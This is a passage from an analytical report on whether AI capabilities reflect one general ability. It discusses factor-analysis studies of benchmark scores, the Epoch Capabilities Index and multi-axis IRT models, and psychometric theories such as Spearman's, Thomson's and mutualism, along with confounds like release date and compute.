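| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then comparison of fit | 1 general factor, 1 smaller | 65.6% |
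| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 factors | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Kaiser's rule | 1 component | 90% |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,000+ models, 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | 1 general factor, 6 specific | – |
| Zhu | 96 entries, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis, Kaiser's rule, visual check | 1 factor | 79.4% |

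The number of factors a study finds depends heavily on its rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues found eight using Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of the variance. This standard is lenient for 60 models and 44 tasks, because even in random data of that size the largest component would have the variance of about three tests, and many others would pass Kaiser's threshold of one test's variance. Some of the eight factors look weak, such as "Social / Ethical Judgment", whose strongest loading is only 0.38. However, all eight reappeared with little change when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models, which would be unlikely if the factors were pure noise. Eight factors may be reasonable for describing models in detail, though one is enough to predict most of their scores.

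The choice of models matters because a factor can only reflect differences among the models in the table. Burnell and colleagues included both instruction-tuned and untuned models, which probably helped language modelling stand out as a separate factor. That contrast would disappear in a table where every model had similar tuning.

The range of models in the table affects the first component's share in the same way. In the body of Krakauer's paper, the share falls from 90% to 77% when he removes the trend in scores over release dates. The abstract instead describes this as a fall by 2024, which would suggest that general ability was splintering as models changed. A separate comparison on the same five tests does show a decline over time, from 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% for those from the next six months. But the later period is less than half as long, so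 its models had less room to differ in general ability. When he instead added new models to the old ones, on a set of four tests, the share stayed above 90% throughout. The share was 64% in his last period, which begins with the first reasoning models, but that period contains only four models. General ability may have splintered, but these samples are too small to establish it.

A narrow set of tests makes a large first component more likely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports a first component that explains 95% of the variance across 23 tasks and ten models. However, the description of the table suggests that its columns are the models. If so, the component mostly reflects that the models find the same tasks hard, which could be true even if their ranking changed from one task to the next. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which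 uses a broader set that mixes safety scores with general capability tests, reports a first component of only 48.7%.

Most tables also have gaps, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Zhu dropped every entry with a missing score, which cut 421 entries to 96 and left mainly the frontier models that evaluators consider worth testing on everything. Epoch AI instead estimated each missing score by finding the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks and averaging their scores, giving closer matches more weight. This keeps far more data, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests will have similar scores on others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test. It could also make models from the same family look more alike than they are, since a Claude model's closest matches are probably often other Claude models.

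These choices can produce very different figures even from one organisation's data. In Epoch AI's PCA, the first component explains about half the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5, whereas the median in its correlation matrix is 0.73. The matrix covers only benchmarks that share at least five models with every other benchmark, while the PCA uses a wider set and fills in missing scores.

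The studies are also not fully independent, because several share a data source. Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Hardy and colleagues all used versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard. Zhu used Artificial Analysis, as did Haznitrama and colleagues. Their agreement on a strong general factor partly reflects which tests those two organisations chose to run, and those tests consist largely of questions that a model can answer in text.

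## Models that give each AI system one ability or several

PCA and factor analysis need a complete table of scores, which rarely exists. Evaluators stop running benchmarks that have saturated, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no test in common. Item response theory (IRT) can handle the gaps because it fits the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties to whatever results are available.

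In the simplest version, the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is $\sigma(\theta_m - \delta_i)$, where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\delta_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. Chess ratings work similarly, and Epoch AI points out that chess puzzles, like players, can have ratings. Most applications also give each question a slope, because some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

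### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The bracket is the gap between the model's capability, $C_m$, and the benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$. The slope, $\alpha_b$, sets how strongly that gap affects the score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

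Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI grid puzzles have a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, which is 4.6 points above both, the curve gives an expected score of 59% on WeirdML (0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37) and 72% on ARC-AGI (0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97). A model at 140 should do better on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (about 25%). Going from 20% to 80% takes around 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better at ranking models near its own level and worse at comparing models that are far apart.

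The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty score would not change the predictions, nor would doubling all the scores and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model, A, took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model, C, took only a hard test and also scored 50%. A third model, B, took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B's capability is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 30 points harder, and C is 30 points more capable than A.

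This works only if B has the same ability on both tests. Suppose B's developer had trained it on material resembling the hard test, raising its score there from 27% to 50%. The hard test would then seem only 20 points harder than the easy one, and C's lead over A would shrink to 20 points, even though neither A nor C had changed. The index thus assumes a single ability in order to put models on one scale, though researchers can also use the index to test that assumption.

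In practice many models serve the same role as B, but the overlap between benchmarks is sparse, so an unusual model can still distort the comparison. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with three or fewer benchmark results and chose the values that minimised the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

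In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the ECI, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. It also allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, since scores close to the floor or ceiling carry little information. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so any rise over time comes from the scores.

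### How well one number fits

One number per model predicts most scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. Across the whole table it was 0.86, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The whole-table figure is somewhat inflated because some benchmarks are easier than others for every model, so the figures for individual benchmarks are a better guide to whether one ability is enough.

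Epoch AI also correlated each benchmark in a set with the ECI. The median correlation was 0.90, which is unsurprising because each benchmark is an input to the index, but the lowest was 0.46.

A high ECI might partly reflect developers training for well-known tests. To check this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities once from recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had publicly reported, and again from recent benchmarks that none had. The first estimates were 0.12 higher on the paper's original scale, where GPT-5 is 0.56 above GPT-4.5. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large about a fifth of the time, so the result is little evidence that developers trained for the tests. It also isn't strong evidence that they didn't, because a developer can train for a test without reporting the score.

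Some of the one-ability model's prediction errors vary by developer, whereas they would look random if a single ability explained all the scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software, the prediction was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests recognising places from images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. The pattern resembles the "Claudiness" component in Epoch AI's PCA, but that analysis used essentially the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

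The pattern has continued in newer models. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* measures it by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but worse elsewhere. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models had beaten their general ECI on software in most generations. Their shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general score. These domain scores can't show whether software skill has grown faster than mathematical skill, because Epoch AI rescales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

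The choice of benchmarks also affects what the single number represents. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence without changing the questions.

Analyzing individual questions avoids the splitting problem and can show finer patterns. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each model a single overall ability but also places every model and question on a two-dimensional map. If two questions are equally easy overall, a model is more likely to correctly answer the one closer to it on the map. The map can therefore show which questions suit which models, even when the models have the same overall ability.

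### Why human scores need more than one axis

A single ability cannot explain the scores once people are added to the table. Graduates in science and engineering solve 98% of ARC-AGI puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many language models do poorly on ARC-AGI but well on GPQA Diamond.

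Suppose a language model scores 60% on both ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond, and the two human groups are combined into one, "skilled generalists". The generalists beat the language model on ARC-AGI but score 38 points below it on GPQA Diamond. In a one-ability model, the expected score always rises with ability, so the ARC-AGI result means the generalists have more ability than the language model and should beat it on GPQA Diamond too. No choice of difficulties and slopes can produce both results, so at least one more ability is necessary.

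This shows that people and AI systems have different profiles, but not that AI systems' abilities vary separately from one another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that people resemble each other enough to share one axis, and language models share another, but that the two axes correlate poorly. On this view, a single number could describe either group well but not the two combined.

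### The four-axis model

In September 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI extended the ECI to four abilities and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Their method is multidimensional IRT. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes its general form, in which each model has a list of abilities and each question has a matching list of loadings. In the four-axis model, benchmarks take the place of questions, and the expected score is

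$$g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is test-taker $m$'s level on ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that ability, and $d_b$ is its difficulty. The term $g_b$ is the score from pure guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-option exam.

The researchers named each axis after seeing which benchmarks depend almost entirely on it:

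| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Frontier models and people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual physics) | Experts still ahead |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA science subsets, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Models ahead of every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | Models about level with skilled generalists |
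| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, ARC (AI2) | No usable comparison |

These axes don't match the five capabilities in this report. Reasoning is spread over at least two axes, and computer use, memory and continual learning have none of their own. The axis names can also mislead. Every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on the science axis, but the researchers think this reflects the tests' reward for broad recall across a field more than the ability to do science. The legacy axis may partly reflect when models came out, because nobody had run its defining benchmarks on models newer than mid-2024.

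The researchers compared versions by having each one predict every score from the others, then summing the log probability densities it assigned to the true scores. The four-axis version scored about 1,000 higher than the one-axis version, with a standard error of 33, and 191 higher than the three-axis version. The improvement over one axis is far too large to be chance, but the one-axis version in this comparison also had to fit human scores, including those on puzzles that people find easy. Some of the gain therefore comes from the difference between people and AI. A comparison on AI systems alone would be better evidence of whether their capabilities advance together.

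The data are also sparse for a model with so many parameters. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per AI system. Many combinations of abilities and loadings explain these scores equally well, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

The researchers therefore added two prior assumptions. The first is a fixed ordering of the human groups, in which an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is that each release in a model family is expected to improve on the one before, and to improve more when more time has passed between them. Results can override the second assumption but not the first. The runs still produced two sets of axes with the ordering alone, but only one once the second assumption was added.

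Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution. It has the same axes and fits the scores equally well, but it places the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and moves 18 older or smaller models. In this solution, frontier models will soon pass every human group in agentic work but are still below the average person in fluid intelligence. Comparisons with people are therefore less certain than any single run suggests.

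The assumption about model families also makes it harder to tell whether capabilities rise together. It nudges the estimates for newer models upwards, even on abilities for which they have few or no scores. On the legacy axis, the positions of recent models come from this assumption and not from results. If all four estimates rise across a family, the assumption may account for some of that shared rise.

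### When one strength can make up for a weakness

The four-axis formula adds the abilities together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Statisticians call this a compensatory model. In a non-compensatory model, the task requires every ability, and the chance of success is the product of the separate chances for each ability.

On a benchmark that requires reasoning and screen control equally, a system might be 3 units above the required level in reasoning and 3 below it in screen control. These sum to zero, so the compensatory model predicts 50%. The non-compensatory model multiplies $\sigma(3)$ (95%) by $\sigma(-3)$ (5%) and predicts about 5%. A system exactly at the required level in both would get 50% in the first model and 25% in the second.

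The non-compensatory version seems more realistic for a single computer-use task. An agent that can't operate the reimbursement portal won't file the expense claim, however well it adds up the receipts. If this version is right, improving a system's strongest ability would do little until its weakest improved.

The non-compensatory version of the four-axis model did not converge, meaning that the calculation never settled on stable estimates. An intermediate version, which adds terms for how abilities interact, converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. These results don't establish that AI abilities compensate for each other. Six scores per test-taker are very few for estimating how abilities combine, and averaging over a benchmark can hide whether one ability makes up for another. If half the tasks need only reasoning and the other half only screen control, a system that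 is excellent at one and hopeless at the other will score about 50% overall, even though neither ability helped with the other's tasks. Results on individual tasks would be a better test.

### Construct validity and the General Scales method

A good fit to the scores doesn't establish what an ability estimate measures. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

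Kearns argues that the dominant factor in many studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. Scores alone aren't enough to separate size from general ability, so Kearns fits what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several capabilities and the capabilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. On results from the Hugging Face leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor and fitted better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than a method based on PCA. The correlations remain, but this approach attributes them to model size, which developers choose.

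The General Scales method starts from what each task requires rather than from correlations. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, presents 18 rubrics that describe increasing levels of demand for abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. An automated process uses the rubrics to rate every question, so one question might be rated as needing a lot of chemistry but little reasoning. The researchers then tested 15 language models on questions from 63 tasks. For each ability, they plotted how often a model succeeded at each level of demand, which shows how high a level it can handle.

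The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, also used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those their questions require. Each benchmark's score is the number of abilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number either claimed or measured. SciBench scored highest, at 40%, and nine of the 14 scored zero. This standard is harsh, because a mathematics test scores lower if it also requires careful reading. Still, the results support the earlier point that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to which abilities it tests.

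Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. The ADeLe Team reports the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The average over the 15 models was 0.82 for new questions from tasks the predictor was trained on, and only slightly lower, at 0.80, for questions from other tasks. On those other tasks, the method did better than predictors trained directly on the text of the questions.

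The ADeLe Team objects to factor analysis mainly because it misses any ability that all the tested models have or all of them lack. For example, if none of the models improved with practice, factor analysis would find no separate factor for continual learning, however important that ability was.

Language models can have only one to three abilities and still be jagged, though the team also thinks these two claims are inconsistent. A factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves a quarter for differences in profile. And if every model fails the same easy question, that failure is a real gap in their abilities but adds nothing to the differences between them.

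General Scales has a similar gap between prediction and explanation. The ADeLe Team found that the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then fit a predictive model and keep the useful dimensions. If quite different lists would predict about as well, good predictions can't show that these 18 abilities are the real parts of a model's competence. The newest models in the study date from around the start of 2025, and the tasks don't cover agents or computer use. The method can describe a model as strong in one ability and weak in another, but it doesn't test whether training the first would change the second.

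### Whether capability scales have equal units

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive at 100 or at 140. It adds that other quantities people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

Lewis disagrees, because the size of each step depends on the S-curve that the researchers chose. Suppose a model family goes from 50% to 88% and then to 98% on one benchmark. With the S-curve, the two steps are nearly equal, at 2.0 and 1.9 units before dividing by the slope. With a straight line from 0% to 100%, the first step is almost four times as large as the second. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, the line fitted the data about as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve.

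Lewis considers this choice a fairly minor problem, since the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, small real improvements could produce large jumps in scores. IRT can correct for this through the benchmarks' slopes, but only by assuming that their curves all have the same basic shape.

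Researchers could avoid this problem by using only questions with equal slopes, so that one unit of ability always adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer. That is a genuine unit, but it measures success at answering test questions, which may not be proportional to ability in mathematics or programming. Alternatively, they could drop the assumption about the curve's shape, but then they could only rank models and couldn't say how far apart they are.

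Measuring time horizons in minutes, which are real units, doesn't solve the problem. Lewis gives the 50% horizon as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI.

The objection undermines claims about size, such as that coding improved twice as fast as mathematics or that one release was a bigger improvement than another, but not claims about order. Rank correlations don't depend on units, and neither does the argument from human scores, which uses only who scored higher than whom. The patterned errors can also remain, because researchers could stretch the capability scale, adjust the curves to match, and get exactly the same predicted scores. In a training experiment, units don't affect which of two copies of a model did better on a spreadsheet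 test, but they do affect any claim that the gain on spreadsheets was half as large as the gain in mathematics.

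## Why scores can rise together: shared ability, shared inputs or shared effort

A single factor can summarise most of the variation in scores without causing it. In an analysis of "Claudiness" for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

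AI has looked like each world at different times. AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict web text were beating specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. But that spending would also make sense if training on one task improved many others.

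If scores rise together only because developers work on many abilities at once, developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, so broad progress would continue only as long as they kept spending.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators don't need to assume a hidden "intelligence" and can instead measure how well and how reliably a model performs over a wide range of tasks. Those measurements are enough for someone choosing a model, but a developer can't learn from them whether training on mathematics will also improve computer use.

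### Spearman, Thomson and mutual reinforcement

Psychologists have argued for a century about why people's scores on different mental tests also rise together. Spearman attributed this to a general "mental energy" used in every mental task, an idea close to Burnham's deep world. Later researchers proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size instead, but none of these is generally accepted as the single cause.

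Godfrey Thomson proposed that test scores can correlate without a general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent processes, called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 bonds that all vary equally between people, and a test score is the sum of the bonds the test uses. If one test uses 810 bonds chosen at random and another uses 640 chosen the same way, they share about 518 on average. Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by $\sqrt{810 \times 640}$, or 518/720 = 0.72. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor give the same correlation. In general, a test that uses a share $p$ of the bonds behaves as if it had a loading of $\sqrt{p}$ on a general factor, even though no such factor exists.

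In a language model, the bonds might be small skills, such as reading a table or noticing a contradiction, that both a physics question and an expense claim can require. But if shared bonds were the only cause, each benchmark would have to use about 79% of all the bonds to produce the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's table.

Critics of Thomson's theory point out that some very narrow tests have high loadings in people, and that brain damage can destroy one ability while sparing the rest. They also note that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks seem to share a lot.

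In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clean water also tend to have more plants and more fish, a biologist wouldn't necessarily look for a general "lake factor", since each of these can help the others. Their equation for the growth of ability $x_i$ comes from models of animal populations:

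$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the speed of growth, $K_i$ is the level the ability would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}x_j$. With two abilities and both $M$ values at 0.5, the final levels are

$$x_1 = \frac{4K_1 + 2K_2}{3}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{2K_1 + 4K_2}{3}$$

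If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are independent and have the same variance across people, the two final abilities still correlate at 0.8. For language models, mutualism would mean positive transfer in both directions, with coding skill helping a model learn mathematics and mathematical skill helping it learn coding.

These explanations are hard to distinguish using scores alone. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) notes that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same covariances. So even with a perfect table of scores from any number of AI systems, we couldn't tell which of the two was correct.

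Following people over time can help explain why scores rise together. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about 18 months apart on average. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Of the theories the researchers compared, only mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow, predicts both effects. But the researchers didn't train anyone, so something else, such as better schooling, could have contributed to both gains.

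### Release date and computing power

Scores can also correlate because newer models are better at everything, even if no ability affects any other. Let a model's score on each of two tests be a common trend plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The noise doesn't correlate, so the covariance is just the variance of the trend, $T$, and the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{T}{T + 1}$$

When the models come from many different years, $T$ might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among models released close together, $T$ might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2. If releases are spread evenly along a steady trend, $T$ grows with the square of the time span, so this 16-fold difference in $T$ requires only a fourfold difference in time span, such as six years compared with 18 months.

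Epoch AI cautions in *benchmark scores are well correlated* that the long time span of the models tested helps explain why METR's time horizons and FrontierMath correlate highly with other benchmarks, even where current models differ. The METR results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will finish in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it is more likely to rank models differently from other benchmarks.

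However, a low correlation among recent models doesn't show that their abilities are separate. The same formula applies if $T$ is the variance of a real general ability. Models released in the same few months probably differ little in that ability too, so the noise will again hide most of the relationship.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, can produce correlations in a similar way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) starts from an established power law that relates a model's error $e$ to its training compute $c$:

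$$\log e = b \log c + a$$

Suppose two benchmarks follow this law, with $b = -0.1$ on one and $b = -0.2$ on the other. Ten times the compute would cut errors by 21% on the first and 37% on the second. If models differed only in compute, they would all fall on a single line and the two benchmarks would rank them identically.

Buying more compute can improve many skills at once, so developers don't have to work on each one separately. The improvement might come from strengthening a single ability, or from helping the model learn thousands of unrelated things from the same text. Compute therefore doesn't clearly fit either of Burnham's worlds.

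### Studies that control for date or compute

Researchers can remove the trend over time by predicting each benchmark score from the model's release date and then correlating the prediction errors. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five tests. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each test's scores. After he removed its effect, all ten correlations between tests were still positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90 with an average of 0.71. He compares this with an average of 0.82 before the correction, but that figure comes from a different set of benchmarks. For these five tests, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance before the correction, which implies an average correlation of about 0.87.

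Zhu applied a similar correction to the 96 leaderboard entries. In a three-factor version of the analysis, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points has a wide 95% interval, from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu counted each model once, however many reasoning settings it had, the fall was 24.1 points. Parallel analysis of the 96 entries still supported only one factor after the correction.

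For 58 entries with known training compute, correcting for date reduced the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but correcting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3. Zhu's likely explanation is that later models are also larger, so the two predictors overlap. The smaller fall doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because the share is a ratio and can rise if a correction removes more from the other factors than from the first.

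Kearns controlled for model size, one of the main things that determine training compute. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

All three studies found that a substantial correlation remained, so the general rise in scores over time probably isn't the whole explanation. Other shared inputs could account for much of what is left. Companies often release a large and a small model on the same day, so correcting for date can't remove the effect of size. It also can't remove differences in reasoning settings, and more reasoning can raise scores on many tests at once.

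Corrections can also remove too much. If extra compute works by raising a general ability, removing the effect of compute also removes part of the ability researchers are looking for. Zhu makes the same point about correcting for release date, since the trend over time includes real progress.

Some evidence suggests that specialised training matters more than model size. Maimon and colleagues report that on seven of their eight factors, the best models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters but had training that closely matched the skill. Size correlated noticeably with only one factor, at 0.72, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accounted for most of that correlation. This fits the view that scores rise together because of how developers train models rather than because of a shared ability. But their table had few very large models, and their method forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so it is poorly suited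 to finding a single ability behind all of them.

Differences in training can also hide a shared ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed when the models took the tests directly, but agreed much more after every model had a short round of reinforcement learning on each test. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from unequal familiarity with the tests. Both tests are mathematical, so the result doesn't show whether equal preparation would also make rankings on reasoning and computer use agree.

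### Errors that multiply over long tasks

A small improvement in a basic skill can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). At 99.5% accuracy, it succeeds about 61% of the time.

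*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this reasoning to relate a model's accuracy on each step, $p$, to the length of task it can finish. A model has a 50% chance of completing a task of $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% increases this length from about 3 steps to 7, but raising it from 99% to 99.5% increases it from about 69 to 138. Progress can therefore look slow on short questions while the length of task a model can finish grows very quickly.

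Making fewer mistakes per step can raise scores in reasoning, agentic work and computer use together, since it helps with all long tasks. It can also make these capabilities look less related than they are. If two models score 99% and 99.5% on short questions, a few lucky answers could reverse their order, yet one will finish far more long tasks than the other.

Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 59-minute time horizon. If its error rate were constant, it would have about a 6% chance of completing a four-hour task, compared with about 20% on METR's fitted curve. Agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, and some long tasks consist mostly of easy steps.

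The scaffold can also change how quickly errors accumulate. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can write code that produces a working 3D world. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short tasks. Its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, so a model's accuracy on isolated steps doesn't fully determine how well it does on long tasks.

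### How one weak ability can limit a whole task

In the non-compensatory model, chances of success also multiply across abilities, so a system can't succeed more often than its weakest ability allows. Suppose a system's reasoning and memory are each adequate for 95% of tasks, but its screen control is adequate for only 10%. If these are independent, it finishes about 9% of the tasks. Perfect reasoning and memory would raise that to only 10%, but raising screen control to 95% would raise it to 86%.

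The correlation between two capabilities can therefore change even without any transfer between them. If we ignore memory and reasoning improves from 50% to 90%, the computer-use score rises by 4 points, from 5% to 9%, when screen control is at 10%. When screen control is at 95%, the same improvement adds 38 points. Once a developer improves screen control that much, computer-use scores would jump and then follow reasoning much more closely.

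Weak continual learning could be a limit of this kind in jobs that last for months. A system that can't retain corrections will keep making the same mistakes, however well it reasons. Most benchmarks wouldn't show this because their tasks don't depend on earlier ones.

A system's weakest ability sets a firm limit only on the parts of a job that the system can't do another way. An agent that clicks badly may be able to write code that does the same work, and one with a small context window can keep notes.

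### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about three situations:

| Explanation | A skill that nobody trained directly | Models of equal date and compute | Training on one skill alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability (Spearman, "deep") | Improves along with the rest | Scores still correlate if general ability varies | All skills improve |
| Many overlapping abilities (Thomson) | Improves if it shares parts with trained skills | Scores correlate most where tests share parts | Skills that share the improved parts also improve |
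| Mutual reinforcement | Improves if trained skills support it | Scores still correlate | Linked skills improve or become easier to learn |
| Shared inputs only | Improves with more compute and general data | Correlation largely disappears | Other skills stay the same |
| Separate effort ("contingent") | Stays the same | Depends on how developers divide their effort | Other skills stay the same |

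Several explanations could be partly right. In the contingent world, scores depend on which skills developers choose to spend on. Among models of the same date and compute, scores on different skills could then be negatively correlated if developers had equal budgets but chose different priorities. The scores would be positively correlated if some developers spent more than others on every skill.

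Burnham proposes looking for an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known unusual tests a biased sample.

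Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is one candidate for a test of a skill that models haven't practised. Its 100 computer-generated positions appear nowhere else, so models can't have memorised the answers. The best model solved less than 40% when the benchmark came out in December 2025, while the two best of five human players each solved 75% of a sample of 20. But new positions don't ensure that the skill is unpractised, because chess is a very common subject in text and a developer could easily generate more puzzles for training.

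The board game Earthborne Rangers is more obscure. Epoch AI plots each model's score on the game against the score its ECI would predict. A close match would count against the contingent explanation, provided developers hadn't trained for the game or something very similar. But it wouldn't show whether the cause was a single ability or shared inputs, because models with more compute might do better at the game either way.

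Comparing models with the same date and training compute would help with that, but developers rarely publish their training compute. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one of two copies of a model on a single skill. If both distant and closely related skills improve, a single ability becomes more plausible. If only skills with similar steps improve, Thomson's explanation fits better. To test for mutual reinforcement, researchers would also need to train both copies on a second skill and see whether the first round of training had made it easier to learn.

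## Whether scores on one capability predict another

Training one of two copies of a model on a single skill requires access to the model and a large budget. Anyone with a table of scores can run a weaker test by using some of the scores to predict the rest.

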